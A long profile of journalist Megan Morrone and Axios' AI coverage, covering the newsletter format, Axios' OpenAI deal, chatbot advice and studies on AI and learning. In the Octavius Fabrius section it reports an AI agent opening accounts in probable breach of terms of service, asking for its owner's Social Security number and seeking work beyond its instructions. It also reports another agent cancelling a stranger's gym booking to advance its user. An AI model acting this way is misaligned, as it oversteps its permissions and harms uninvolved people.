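# Megan Morrone's Axios coverage of generative AI, AI safety and AI policy

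## Megan Morrone's career and her work at Axios

Megan Morrone is an American journalist and the technology editor of Axios, a US news company that publishes short articles and email newsletters on politics, business and technology. Since September 2023 she has written there about generative AI, software that produces text, images or code on request, and has edited many issues of AI+, Axios' newsletter on artificial intelligence. Her subjects include chatbots and their users, the safety promises chatbot companies make, and the rules governments propose. Before taking the job, she spent about two decades in technology media, mostly explaining consumer products and online safety to ordinary users.

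### Career before Axios

Morrone worked on air and as a producer at TechTV, a cable channel about computing, where she appeared on the program *The Screen Savers* until 2003. She then spent eleven years as a writer and editor for Microsoft. Much of that work was security advice for consumers. She developed and wrote material for the company's Safety and Security Center and contributed to its blog *Security Tips & Talk*.

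Morrone's podcasting overlapped with her Microsoft years. In 2007 and 2008 she co-hosted *Jumping Monkeys*, a show about raising children around technology, with Leo Laporte, a former *Screen Savers* host who had founded the podcast network TWiT. She returned to the network in 2015 and stayed until June 2019. TWiT's profile page, *Megan Morrone*, lists *Tech News Weekly*, *iOS Today* and the interview show *Triangulation* among her programs.

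She moved into editing written news at Medium, an online publishing platform. There she oversaw all of Debugger, a gadget and consumer technology publication that Medium launched in 2020, according to Roush (2023) in *Axios hires Morrone as tech editor*. From June 2021 to November 2022 she was a senior editor at Protocol, a technology news site. The Org's professional profile, *Megan Morrone*, says she launched Protocol's Workplace section and managed six reporters who covered remote work, labor and management. She then worked on contract for Morning Brew, a newsletter company. IT Brew's *Megan Morrone* describes her as the former interim editor of HR Brew, the company's human resources newsletter. Roush reported on September 7, 2023 that Axios had hired her and she would start the following week.

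She was already covering generative AI by then. On August 28, 2023, IT Brew published her article *For this security company, AI hallucinations are a feature, not a bug*, about Jericho Security, which used language models to write fake phishing emails. Businesses could send these to their own staff to test whether they would be tricked into clicking a harmful link. The headline plays on the common complaint that AI systems make things up. Morrone reported that the emails drew on data that brokers sell on the dark web, mostly from social media. The company wrote them with a privately hosted model that ran on top of OpenAI's GPT-4. She also reported that it had used people's phone numbers in internal trials and then stopped.

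Nearly everything in the article comes from the company's chief executive, Sage Wohns, and the one outside statistic comes from Darktrace, another security vendor. It is a product story with some good questions, but Morrone did not test the product. She divided the piece with labels such as "Why it matters" and "How it works", so she was already using something close to the Axios format before she worked there.

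### The AI+ newsletter

Axios launched AI+ about two months before Morrone joined. The newsletter grew out of Login, a general technology newsletter that reporter Ina Fried had written since March 2017 and whose first issue featured Bill Gates on Microsoft's work in artificial intelligence. On July 14, 2023, Axios (2023) told Login's subscribers that it would become AI+ the next Monday, with Fried and Ryan Heath as hosts. Fried promised to cover the field's companies, products and leaders, as well as "the many ways its innovations could go awry". AI+ would include interviews with people at the forefront of AI, reviews of new products, and features on conflicts between AI and political or social interests, and would continue to cover other technology news.

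A typical issue is 1,100 to 1,250 words long, and Axios prints the expected reading time, four or five minutes, at the top. The host greets the reader in the first person. The lead story follows under the heading "1 big thing", then two or three more items, a list of links to other news called "Training data", and finally a joke or curiosity under "+ This". On September 12, 2025, Axios added a special Friday edition, AI+Government, about how governments regulate, buy and use AI.

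The newsletter's writers have changed over time. By spring 2026 the sign-up line named Fried, Madison Mills, Ashley Gold and Maria Curi, but not Morrone. In November, *AI employees sound alarm* (Allen, 2026) still described Mills as a co-author of the weekday newsletter. Morrone's name usually appears at the end of an issue, where Axios thanks her for editing it. In September 2025 Axios thanked her together with Scott Rosenberg, who had edited Login. She does not edit every issue. In February 2026 Axios thanked Mackenzie Weinger for editing one. Axios credited Morrone alone later that month and again in late March, for an issue that linked to Axios news of a verdict against Meta and YouTube. These credits show that she worked on an issue, but not how much she edited it.

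She sometimes hosts the newsletter and also writes articles under her own name. Her Axios author page, *Megan Morrone*, lists her as editor of technology.

### Smart Brevity

Everyone who writes for AI+ uses Smart Brevity, Axios' house style of very short articles with sections labeled "Why it matters," "Yes, but" and so on. Axios also sells the method to other organizations through its Axios HQ business. Axios HQ's guide, *Smart Brevity 101*, tells writers to picture one real reader, keep the headline under 60 characters, state the most important detail in a single sentence, then explain why it matters, and stop as soon as possible. Because people skim, the aim is to fit the news and its significance onto the first screen of a phone. The article *How Axios is reinventing text journalism with smart brevity* cites Axios research that readers spend an average of 26 seconds on an article.

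An item that Morrone edited, four sentences and about a hundred words long, shows the parts of the format. In its opening sentence, which has no label, Axios (2026) reported in AI+ on April 29 that Amazon's cloud service would offer OpenAI's models. "Why it matters" gives the context that OpenAI and Microsoft had announced a revised partnership a day earlier. Under "Driving the news," Axios adds that customers will soon be able to use the models, and OpenAI's coding tool Codex, through Amazon. "Between the lines" contains the interpretation that OpenAI hopes to win more business customers by being available from whatever cloud provider they already use.

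It takes half a minute to read, and the first line alone gives the news. But its brevity makes it less clear and leaves out some details. The "Why it matters" sentence ties the revised partnership to a requirement that developers use Microsoft's cloud. Presumably the older terms imposed that requirement and the revision loosened it, which allowed the Amazon deal, but the reader has to work this out. The piece also gives no price, no date beyond "soon", and no source for its account of OpenAI's motives.

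The format makes it easy to include an objection. The lead item of the same issue was about Biohub, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's nonprofit, which had pledged $500 million over five years for better AI simulations of human biology and hopes eventually to cure all disease. Biohub had given Axios the news first, which can tempt a reporter to repeat an announcement uncritically. The writer needed only one line, under "Yes, but", to point out that the goal would probably take more than five years and more than $500 million. The format's weakness is that it gives every objection about the same space, whether the objection is minor or fatal to the claim.

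The coverage is weaker at explaining methods. On June 25, in another issue that Morrone edited, Axios (2026) ran an item about "AI search collapse", the idea that search tools which draw on AI-written pages will give increasingly similar answers. The evidence was a set of simulations by Graphite, a company that advises businesses on their visibility in AI search. To its credit, Axios disclosed that commercial interest, but it did not report how many models Graphite simulated, how it measured similarity or how large the effect was, so readers could not judge whether the simulation resembled real search. The lead item that day reported that use of Codex was accelerating and that its users were still few, but gave no figure for either.

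The newsletter format also leaves little room for long arguments. In a lead story on June 29, Axios (2026) quoted or paraphrased eight named people on the US government's efforts to restrict access to the most capable AI models. That is a wide range of opinion for a newsletter item, but most of the eight got only a sentence or two, and none of them answered another's point.

Axios HQ answers this sort of complaint by saying that Smart Brevity is "short, not shallow", and that texts in the style are about half the usual length with all the important substance intact. The guide doesn't test that claim. The New Republic, in a review of the book *Smart Brevity* by Axios' three founders, conceded that the prose was taut and pleasant to read but found very little advice on keeping depth or nuance while cutting. The criticism seems right for research findings and safety claims, where the value of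 a result depends on how someone obtained it, but it matters much less for a story about a cloud contract.

### Bylined, co-written and edited work

Morrone's connection to a given text can take three forms, and they support quite different conclusions about her.

Megan Morrone's Axios author page features two articles published under her byline in spring 2026, "AI optimism collides with public fear" (March 26) and "AI meets egg freezing" (April 2). The choice of sources and the framing in these articles are reasonable evidence of how she reports, though other editors will have handled the copy.

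Morrone's co-written work comes from newsletter issues that she and a colleague hosted together, in items that name no separate author. The July 2 issue of AI+ (Axios, 2025) opened with a greeting from "Megan and Scott", evidently Scott Rosenberg, above a lead story on whether AI weakens human thinking. The issue credits a copy editor but no other editor. Its most opinionated passage is labeled "Our thought bubble", and nobody outside the newsroom can tell which of the two wrote a particular sentence. The web version, Axios' *AI's great brain-rot experiment* (2025), has a closing paragraph that the newsletter lacked.

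Edited work is written by someone else and appears in an issue that credits Morrone as editor. One example is the June 29 story on access to AI models, in an issue hosted by Fried. The story ends with the judgment that such access is "becoming too valuable to leave to opaque government discretion". Morrone's editing credit does not make this policy opinion hers, since editors routinely let through conclusions they do not share. A first-person passage in the June 25 issue is easier to misattribute to her. It describes a journalist with years of experience in cybersecurity who now lets AI agents (systems that take actions on a user's behalf) file expense reports and book hair appointments. Morrone wrote about security for Microsoft, so the description might seem to fit her, but Mills hosted that issue and nothing except the editing credit links the passage to Morrone.

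Axios' house rules make Morrone's opinions even harder to infer. VandeHei (2025), Axios' chief executive, described them in *Axios Finish Line*. Axios has no opinion section, asks all employees not to express political leanings in public or on social media, and puts each new writer and editor through a Smart Brevity "boot camp". It aims to cover every topic, including AI, "clinically and unemotionally, like a doctor". The line about government discretion suggests that Axios doesn't always follow these rules strictly. Still, when an article by Morrone contains no view on AI regulation, the rules are enough to explain it, and a "Yes, but" in her copy may come as much from the template as from her own skepticism.

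### Axios' agreement with OpenAI

Axios covers OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and also receives money from it. The 2023 Login issue that announced AI+ also reported that the Associated Press had licensed part of its archive to OpenAI. Eighteen months later, on January 15, 2025, Axios announced its own deal with the company. Axios (2025) reported that under the three-year agreement, OpenAI would pay for new local newsrooms in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. ChatGPT would use Axios journalism in its answers, with attribution and links, and Axios could build its own products with OpenAI's technology. OpenAI (2025) described the arrangement as a content partnership and funding for local news.

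VandeHei (2025) wrote in *Axios, OpenAI go big in local* that all Axios staff now had access to OpenAI's enterprise product, and that Axios wanted AI to help create, distribute and earn money from its journalism but "not to report stories". The size of OpenAI's payment is secret, and VandeHei would call it only "significant" when Nieman Lab asked. Nieman Lab's *OpenAI will fund four Axios Local newsrooms* (2025) noted that OpenAI had never before funded newsrooms directly.

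The two companies have since expanded the deal, adding nine newsletters in 2026 for a total of thirteen, according to the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) article *Axios Wants to Save Local News with AI* (2026). CJR also reported that Axios lets OpenAI train its models on Axios' free published coverage, a term that neither company had mentioned in its January 2025 announcement. Both companies declined to tell CJR whether the contract prevents Axios from suing OpenAI.

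Axios also uses generative AI to help reporters write in its house style. In OpenAI's *How Axios uses AI to help deliver high-impact local journalism* (2026), Axios' chief operating officer, Allison Murphy, described the "Axiomizer", a custom version of ChatGPT that reads a reporter's draft and suggests a sharper headline and a clearer "Why it matters". Murphy was speaking about the local newsrooms and did not mention the national technology desk.

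Axios only occasionally discloses the relationship. *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026), a July article about another OpenAI media deal, ends with a note saying that Axios' own agreement "allows OpenAI to access part of Axios' story archives", helps fund the local launches and provides some AI tools, and that "Axios has editorial independence." CJR found that Axios leaves such a note out of most of its OpenAI coverage unless the subject is media deals. The AI+ issue of April 29, 2026 fits that pattern, since three of its four main items concerned OpenAI and none carried a disclosure. An anonymous Axios employee told CJR that the lack of transparency had contributed to unease among reporters.

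VandeHei told CJR that the contract is "silent" on editorial independence because both sides took it for granted. That is weaker than a written guarantee, but CJR reported no case in which the agreement had changed a story, and it did not connect the deal with Morrone. It noted that Axios had kept covering the allegations about ChatGPT's role in teenage suicides and OpenAI's court fight with Elon Musk, and that much of this coverage came from the national technology desk, where Morrone is an editor.

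## Reporting on chatbots and AI agents as products

Axios' *Meet Octavius Fabrius, the AI agent who applied for 278 jobs*, published under Morrone's byline on March 4, 2026, is about an AI agent's job search. Nearly the same text led that day's issue of the newsletter Axios' *AI+* (2026), which Morrone also edited.

### The software behind the agent

Octavius Fabrius ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a language model operate a computer on its owner's behalf. The developer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and it was previously called WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. *Agents Unleashed*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists managing calendars, summarizing emails and sending reminders as typical tasks. Roytburg (2026), in *Who is OpenClaw creator Peter Steinberger?*, called it "a kind of digital employee". OpenAI had hired Steinberger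 by mid-February, according to Fortune's *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* (2026).

OpenClaw has no language model of its own. A program called the Gateway runs continuously on the owner's machine and connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Slack, the tools the agent can use, and an outside language model. For Fabrius, that model was Opus 4.6, from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. The owner gives instructions by text message. The United Nations University's *The lobster in the machine* explains that every 30 minutes, unless the owner changes the setting, the agent reads a checklist and decides whether anything on it needs action. This feature matters most for Morrone's story, since it lets an OpenClaw agent return to a task all week without a new message, while an ordinary chatbot waits for the next question.

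### The job search

Dan Botero, head of engineering at Anon, created the agent to try out the software and suggested that it get a government job. The agent needed to buy a web domain for that, so Botero gave it a virtual credit card with a limited budget and asked it to pay him back. It then began looking for any paid work, including jobs he had not told it to get.

The agent first created a Hotmail account, a LinkedIn profile and a page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Botero told Morrone he was "pretty sure" this broke the companies' terms of service. Its LinkedIn profile read, "I'm not a human pretending to be good with AI—I am AI". The agent also started a Substack newsletter, where it wrote about how hard it was to get a job.

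In one week the agent applied for 278 jobs on LinkedIn and Craigslist, as well as to two startup accelerators and two hackathons. It also tried to set up a limited liability company, found that it needed a Social Security number, and asked Botero for his, but he declined. One employer, a seller of menopause supplements, was "definitely interested" and gave the agent a trial copywriting assignment. The agent failed, and the hiring manager said the writing "was too AI obvious unfortunately."

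Botero also gave Morrone the agent's email address so that she could question it directly. When she asked about its existence, it replied that it had "something that feels like experience" but could not tell whether this was consciousness or a convincing imitation. It claimed not to know what its training data contained, then asserted that "a lot of it was taken" from people who had never consented. It called this unfair and wrote that the people who build such systems should be grappling with compensation, consent and attribution.

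### How far the evidence goes

Morrone makes clear that this was one man's experiment. One case is enough to show that an agent with a small budget can open accounts, send hundreds of applications and get as far as a work trial, but not how often agents do such things or how employers respond. She reports one promising reply and doesn't say what happened to the other 277 applications.

Even that one case relies largely on information from Botero and his agent. Morrone gives no source for the figure of 278. She is open that the "definitely interested" reply comes from the agent's LinkedIn profile, but this means the evidence for the agent's best result is text the agent wrote about itself. She doesn't name the supplement company or explain how she got the hiring manager's comment. She also includes no comment from LinkedIn, GitHub or Hotmail about the probable breach of their terms, although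 Microsoft owns all three and one call might have been enough.

Botero's employer may also have had an interest in the story. The web version describes Anon as "a company working on authentication for agents", meaning how an agent proves who it is when it logs in. A story about an agent opening accounts all over the internet is good publicity for that business. The newsletter calls Anon "an AI integration platform" and doesn't mention authentication, and neither version points out the connection.

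Morrone writes twice that the agent acted "autonomously", and opens with the prospect of agents operating "free of human supervision". But in her own account, Botero proposed the first goal, supplied the card, created the debt that led the agent to look for work, and refused to give it his Social Security number. A week later he described the experiment at greater length on the AI-Curious podcast. The notes to that episode, *The Wild Story of “Octavius Fabrius,” the World’s First AI Agent* (2026), list a segment on "coaching an agent like a manager", which suggests a good deal more human help than the Axios article conveys, though some of the coaching may have come after the week Morrone describes.

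The podcast also reported that LinkedIn had since taken down the agent's profile and that the agent had found "a real paid role", in the words of the episode notes, with a company named ChartGEX. The episode's title says only that the agent had "(kind of)" landed a job. The notes don't describe the work or the pay, and they link to ChartGEX's sign-up page with a referral code in the agent's name, so the role may have been closer to promotion than to employment.

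Morrone's handling of the email exchange is uneven. She introduces the agent's remarks about consciousness as "a familiar simulation of self-reflection", so readers know not to take them as a report of an inner life. But she drops that caution when she gets to the training data, writing that the agent "tattled on" Anthropic, as if it were an employee with inside knowledge. A language model has no memory of how a company collected its training text. It can reproduce a complaint that writers and artists have made in public for years, and a question about consent makes that more likely. The complaint may be correct, but the agent's agreement adds no evidence for it. Morrone does include the agent's admission that it didn't know what was in the data, from which an attentive reader could work out that it had no inside knowledge. A comment from Anthropic, or from someone who studies training data,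 would have been more useful than the second half of the agent's answer.

Her closing point, that more autonomy makes it harder to say who is responsible for what an agent does, is stronger than the anecdote she bases it on. In August 2026 the programmer Willison (2026), in *11 posts tagged “openclaw”*, quoted another OpenClaw agent running the same Anthropic model. It had discovered that an Australian gym's booking system let anyone cancel other people's reservations. It tested this on the first person on a waiting list, a stranger who lost their place as a result, and its user moved from fourth to third. Fabrius, by contrast, had mostly wasted employers' time.

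### Advice on using chatbots

Eight days before the Fabrius article, Morrone (2026) advised readers of *Finish Line*, Axios' evening newsletter, to stop using chatbots as if they were Google and to treat them as collaborators whose work needs checking. She recommended that readers keep prompting after the first answer, be skeptical of polished output, and tell the chatbot at the start how to behave, for example to flag uncertainty. All three recommendations come from a study Anthropic had just published of people using its own product.

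Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) draws on 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. The professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller had worked with Anthropic to list 24 behaviors that describe safe and effective use of AI, 11 of which can be observed in a chat. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 model marked each of the 11 as present or absent in each conversation. The Index reports consistent results across days of the week and across languages, but no comparison of the model's labels with human judgments.

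Morrone's "stunning stat" was that users told Claude how they wanted it to interact with them in only 30% of conversations. The true share of people who do this may be higher, because anyone who had already saved such instructions in the chatbot's settings, as she recommends, would have little reason to repeat them in the conversation, where the study could count them.

The advice to keep prompting has a similar problem. Users refined their work in 85.7% of conversations, and those conversations contained an average of 2.67 other fluency behaviors, against 1.33 in the rest. But a longer conversation gives a user more chances to show any of these behaviors. Anthropic warns that its findings are correlational, and it didn't measure whether the fluent users got better answers. A month later, *America's next class war* (2026), an Axios column that Morrone didn't write, reported that experienced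 users do get better results, based on another Anthropic study of Claude conversations.

Morrone also overstates one finding when she writes that "the more polished the output, the less users question it." Anthropic compared conversations in which Claude produced something, such as code or a document, with those in which it did not, and did not rate how polished the output was. When Claude produced something, users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question its reasoning, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 5.2 points less likely to notice missing context. These differences are modest, and Anthropic acknowledges that users may have tested the code or checked the document elsewhere.

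Morrone says that the study came from Anthropic and concerned Claude, but she leaves out the limits that Anthropic lists, including that its users were likely early adopters already comfortable with AI. A sentence on the sample would have fitted easily in a 463-word newsletter. She concludes, "It's not always them; it's you." That may often be true, but it is also a convenient message for a company that sells a chatbot, and Morrone had no independent evidence to weigh against it.

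Her weakest tip is the prompt "Fact-check yourself and show me your sources." It is not in the Anthropic study, whose sample prompts ask Claude to challenge the user's assumptions, explain its reasoning first or say what it is uncertain about. A second pass can catch a slip, and a chatbot with web search may find a page that contradicts its first answer. But the same model does the checking, with the same gaps in its knowledge, and without search it may only repeat the error more confidently or cite sources that don't exist. Asking for sources is the more useful half of the prompt, provided the reader opens them.

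Morrone also suggests asking a different chatbot the same question, which is better because a second model is less likely to make the same random mistake. But AI companies train their models on much of the same text, so two chatbots can agree and both be wrong. Her advice that readers check the facts themselves is sounder than either of her examples.

### A fertility company's predictions

Axios' *AI meets egg freezing* (2026), Morrone's April 2 article about the fertility platform Sunfish, also relies mostly on company data. Sunfish was launching a program that predicts how many mature eggs a patient can expect to freeze and what that will cost. If she misses the target, the company pays for a second cycle. In a press release the same day, Sunfish (2026) announced the program as the "industry's first" of its kind.

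Morrone reports that 70.8% of Sunfish's patients achieve pregnancy, against a national average of 54.3%. She doesn't give the patients' ages or say whether both figures count success per patient or per cycle, and without that information readers can learn little from the comparison. The figures also measure pregnancy, while the new product predicts a number of eggs. Morrone should have questioned the guarantee too. She doesn't say who sets the target, and if Sunfish does, it has a reason to aim low because it pays when the target is missed.

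Morrone's objections are well chosen, though. She points out that historical fertility data comes mostly from white and affluent patients, so the predictions may be less accurate for other people, and that regulators may not accept Sunfish's description of its product as financial planning rather than medical advice. She also calls most consumer AI for parents, such as chatbot tutors, AI toys and digital companions for toddlers, "impractical and potentially problematic", which is unusually blunt for Axios. Her preference for Sunfish's narrow use of a large body of medical data is reasonable, but she cites no evidence on how the other products perform.

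### The launch and closure of Sora

Axios' *AI+* (2024) led on December 10 with OpenAI's release of the video generator Sora to paying ChatGPT customers. Morrone and Scott Rosenberg edited the issue, so the item counts as edited work. The longer web version, Axios' *With OpenAI's Sora, the AI video flood is here* (2024), called the release "an at-scale experiment" in what happens when people make and watch large amounts of realistic fake video.

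The account of Sora's limits relied on an early review by Marques Brownlee, who noticed objects appearing and disappearing, particularly when something moved in front of them. The item reported that OpenAI would restrict uploads of images of people, start with somewhat conservative moderation, and try to prevent impersonation and child sexual abuse material. It predicted that users would push the tool until they had demonstrated "every possible awful output". Associated Press' *OpenAI releases AI video generator Sora but limits how it depicts people* (2024) stated more clearly that most users could not depict people at all, which was the main restriction.

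Axios left out some details relevant to Sora's safeguards. According to techyes' *Openai sora text to video ai launch* (2024), a copy of a report by The Verge, the 20-second videos that Axios mentioned were available only on the $200-a-month plan, and the cheaper plan allowed only five seconds. The expensive plan also let customers download videos without a watermark, which matters in a story about fake footage. The same report attributes two remarks on moderation to Rohan Sahai, Sora's product lead, whereas Axios credited them to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

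OpenAI announced on March 24, 2026, that it would discontinue the standalone Sora app it had launched the previous September, along with the Sora website and developer interface. Ina Fried wrote Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), as her Axios author page, *Ina Fried*, confirms. Morrone edited the newsletter issue about the closure, in which the host admitted to hardly using Sora in months. The app had reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT, but by January downloads had fallen 45%. It also used a lot of computing power that OpenAI wanted for other work. Disney's planned $1 billion investment, under which it was to license its characters for Sora videos, also fell through.

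According to a notice on OpenAI's launch post, *Sora is here* (2024), Sora has been unavailable since April 26. The 2024 item discussed how society would cope with Sora's videos, but not what they cost to make or whether people would keep making them. Sora may return. Later in 2026, the technology news site The Information reported on a plan to bring it back (*OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*).

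## Reporting on what AI does to thinking, work and mental health

Morrone and Scott Rosenberg co-wrote two items in the AI+ issue of July 2, 2025 about people who use a chatbot to do part of their thinking. The lead item is about whether writers lose something when ChatGPT helps with an essay. The second is about managers who consult AI before promoting or firing someone.

### The MIT essay study

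The lead item covered a paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that had attracted a lot of press the month before. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) asked 54 people to write short essays while electroencephalography (EEG) recorded their brain signals through electrodes on the scalp. For three sessions, one group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine, and the third had no tools. In a fourth session, 18 participants from the ChatGPT and no-tools groups swapped conditions. The study took four months.

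The researchers mainly measured connectivity, or how closely the signals at different points on the scalp were linked. It was strongest in the group without tools, weaker with search and weakest with ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting what they had just written. When they had to write without tools in the fourth session, they still showed reduced connectivity in two frequency bands. That result is the most relevant to the "cognitive debt" in the paper's subtitle, the idea that relying on the tool has harmful effects that build up and continue after people stop using it.

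Axios told readers that, "very roughly speaking", people with more help had less "brain activity, or 'neural connectivity'". The hedge was needed because connectivity is not the same as activity. The researchers' project page, *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, lists among the study's limitations that they had not examined changes in signal power. Morrone and Rosenberg also left out the quoting problem, the easiest finding for a general reader to grasp, and the fourth session, the only part of the experiment that tested whether any effects lasted after the chatbot was taken away. They used the phrase "cognitive debt" near the end of the item without having explained it.

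They were better on the study's weaknesses. They reported that it was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed, that it had drawn criticism for its design, small size and reliance on EEG, and that the researchers urged caution. They named no critic, although *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* (Jones, 2025) had quoted one a week earlier. The educational psychologist Guido Makransky found the paper interesting but said that students "would and should interact with AI in a different way" in the real world.

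*Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a detailed critique published in January 2026 by Stanković, Hirche and colleagues, largely supports the pair's caution. The critics calculated that the design needed about 159 participants to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. (At the more usual 80%, the same calculation gives roughly 100, still far above the study's 54.) They could not tell how the researchers had chosen up to 1,000 statistical tests on the EEG data or how consistently they had corrected for running so many. They also found that the paper reports one fourth-session result in opposite directions in two places. The critique weakens the pattern in Axios' summary too, because people who used a search engine could quote their essays about as well as people who had no help. On that measure, more help did not steadily mean worse results.

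The item's headline was "AI's great brain-rot experiment". Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025), in *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, ask journalists not to use "brain rot" about their work, and Morrone and Rosenberg quote that request in the item. In their defense, "experiment" probably refers not to the MIT study but to society's rush to adopt AI, which they describe as "a vast uncontrolled experiment on human subjects". But the item opens with the study, so most people will connect it with the headline. The headline is an odd choice for an item whose main point is that nobody knows the effects yet.

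The researchers were asking a lot, though, because their list of unwelcome words includes "harm" and "impact negatively", while their own abstract concludes that ChatGPT users "consistently underperformed at neural, linguistic, and behavioral levels". Morrone and Rosenberg wrote that the study's conclusions were "laced with cautions and caveats", which is a fair description of the project page but overstates the caution in the abstract. That difference would have been worth noting in a "Yes, but" item.

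The pair's best idea in the item is to recall Nicholas Carr's 2008 *Atlantic* cover story "Is Google Making Us Stupid?" and point out that researchers now treat Google as the healthier alternative. They cite a University of Pennsylvania study that found that people who researched a topic with a chatbot tended to learn it less deeply than people who used ordinary web search. They leave open whether the comparison is reassuring, since people survived Google, or a sign that expectations have dropped. In their gloomier "thought bubble," they predict that a society that has not slowed AI over fears of human extinction will hardly do so over cognitive debt.

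### Experiments on learning since then

Morrone and Rosenberg concluded that generative AI was "simply too new" for there to be any useful or trustworthy data on cognition, learning, memory, problem-solving or creativity. That was too sweeping even in July 2025. Bastani and colleagues had already run a randomized experiment in Turkish high schools, in which students who practiced math with GPT-4 later did worse without it. A version of the tutor that gave hints reduced the harm. One experiment isn't conclusive, but it was useful data, and it measured learning more directly than EEG does.

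Later research includes *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), which reports randomized trials with 1,222 people. In the first trial, some participants had a GPT-5 assistant for 12 fraction problems, and then everyone did three more alone. Those who had lost the assistant solved 57% of the final problems, compared with 74% for those who never had it, and skipped problems almost twice as often. The researchers saw a flaw in this result because they had excluded people who did badly in the practice round, which weak participants with AI could pass by copying answers. When they screened everyone beforehand in a second trial, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant.

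Contractor and Reyes (2026) got the opposite result in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing or carbon capture, and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. On a test taken immediately afterward without any help, the students allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

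The two experiments' results probably differ because people used the AI differently. Liu and colleagues had loaded their assistant with the solutions, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". They also lost nothing by getting a problem wrong. Most said they had mainly asked for answers, and that group solved 65% of the final problems in the second trial. People who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Contractor and Reyes rewarded good performance, and their students most often asked ChatGPT to explain concepts. The few who had it do the work for them wrote better essays on the day, but that advantage was gone a week later. Neither team assigned people to use the AI in a particular way, so some of these differences may come from the kind of person who asks for answers.

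Contractor and Reyes also fixed the time available, whereas a student doing homework can let the chatbot finish the assignment and stop. *PAUSE* (2026), a paper about a self-reflection tool for AI users, summarizes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems it could solve, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. This result is more worrying than anything in the MIT study because it comes from real coursework.

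Teachers can change how students use the tool, and *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) suggests that doing so improves learning. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026), a review of research on AI and human abilities, concludes that outcomes depend on the technology, its design and how people use it. An updated version of the July item could therefore offer something more helpful than a statement that the data isn't there. This doesn't apply to the claim about brains, as *PAUSE* still described the MIT paper as a preprint in September 2026.

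Contractor and Reyes found the research on working adults just as mixed. They cite one study in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who had AI help while learning a new code library did much worse when they were tested without it.

### Managers who consult AI about their staff

The second item in the July issue is about a different risk at work, that a manager's reliance on AI may harm someone else. It draws on an online survey of 1,342 full-time US managers, which Resume Builder, a company that helps people write résumés, ran in late June 2025. Axios reported that 65% used AI at work and that 94% of those used it "to make decisions about the people who report to them".

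The 94% applies only to managers who already use AI. They make up 65% of the 1,342 surveyed, or about 872 people, and 94% of those is about 820, or 61% of the whole sample. "Over half" of the 820 used AI to assess whether an employee should get a promotion, get a raise or lose their job. That is at least 410 people, just under a third of the managers surveyed. This is still a lot of managers, but a reader who remembers only the 94% will greatly overestimate how common the practice is.

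The most alarming figure, that 20% of managers let AI make decisions without human input, is also the least clear. The item doesn't specify which group of managers the percentage refers to. If it refers to the 820 who use AI for personnel matters, it represents about 164 people, or 12% of the sample. The item also doesn't specify what the decisions were, and letting software pick a training course without checking is very different from letting it pick whom to fire.

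A poll like this can show that the practice exists and roughly which tools these managers prefer (a little over half of those using AI for personnel matters used ChatGPT), but not how common the practice is among American managers. If Resume Builder had drawn its sample at random, the 61% would be accurate to within about three points. But managers who answer online surveys may well be keener on software than others, and a larger sample would not correct for that. Morrone and Rosenberg give the date, sample size and type of respondent, but they don't say how Resume Builder recruited these people, whether it weighted the answers, or how it worded the questions. They also don't mention that the company gets publicity from a startling number about layoffs.

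Under "Yes, but", they admit that the data does not show how managers are using AI, and that managers might be organizing notes for performance reviews or asking ChatGPT, "Who should I lay off next?" They are right to raise this doubt, which undercuts their opening claim that managers are trusting AI with "high-stakes decisions". The headline, "AI is becoming the new HR, survey finds", is also a problem because a single survey can't show that anything is becoming more common.

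The sourcing is also thin. The item attributes its warning about discrimination suits and other litigation to "experts", but the only person it quotes on lawsuits is Stacie Haller, Resume Builder's own chief career adviser, who says "I'm imagining there could be lawsuits". An employment lawyer would have been a better choice. The independent source is Lynda Gratton, a professor at London Business School, who says AI can usefully summarize employee feedback but repeats any bias already in the system. Her comment is the most informative part of the item, especially because most of the managers who used AI this way were confident it was fair, and only a third of them had formal training in what it can and cannot do.

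Morrone and Rosenberg therefore held the two pieces of research to different standards. They attached warnings to a controlled experiment and then said that no trustworthy data existed, but they gave a company's opinion poll only one caveat about interpretation and none about its sample.

### Chatbots as emotional support

The July 2 issue ends with a co-written joke that replacing your therapist with ChatGPT is out and replacing your psychedelic guide with it is in. Six days earlier, Anthropic had released a study of people who use Claude for emotional support. Axios covered that study and a later report on teenagers, but it is unconfirmed whether Morrone worked on either article, so they are not evidence of how she reports.

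Anthropic's study drew on more than 4.5 million conversations, according to the summary *Claude for Affective Use*. The company sorted them with Clio, a tool that groups similar chats and removes identifying details so that researchers see patterns rather than individual conversations. Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reported that 2.9% of conversations were "affective", meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need, such as seeking relationship advice. That is roughly 130,000 conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up 0.5%, and romantic or sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Users tended to sound more positive as affective conversations went on.

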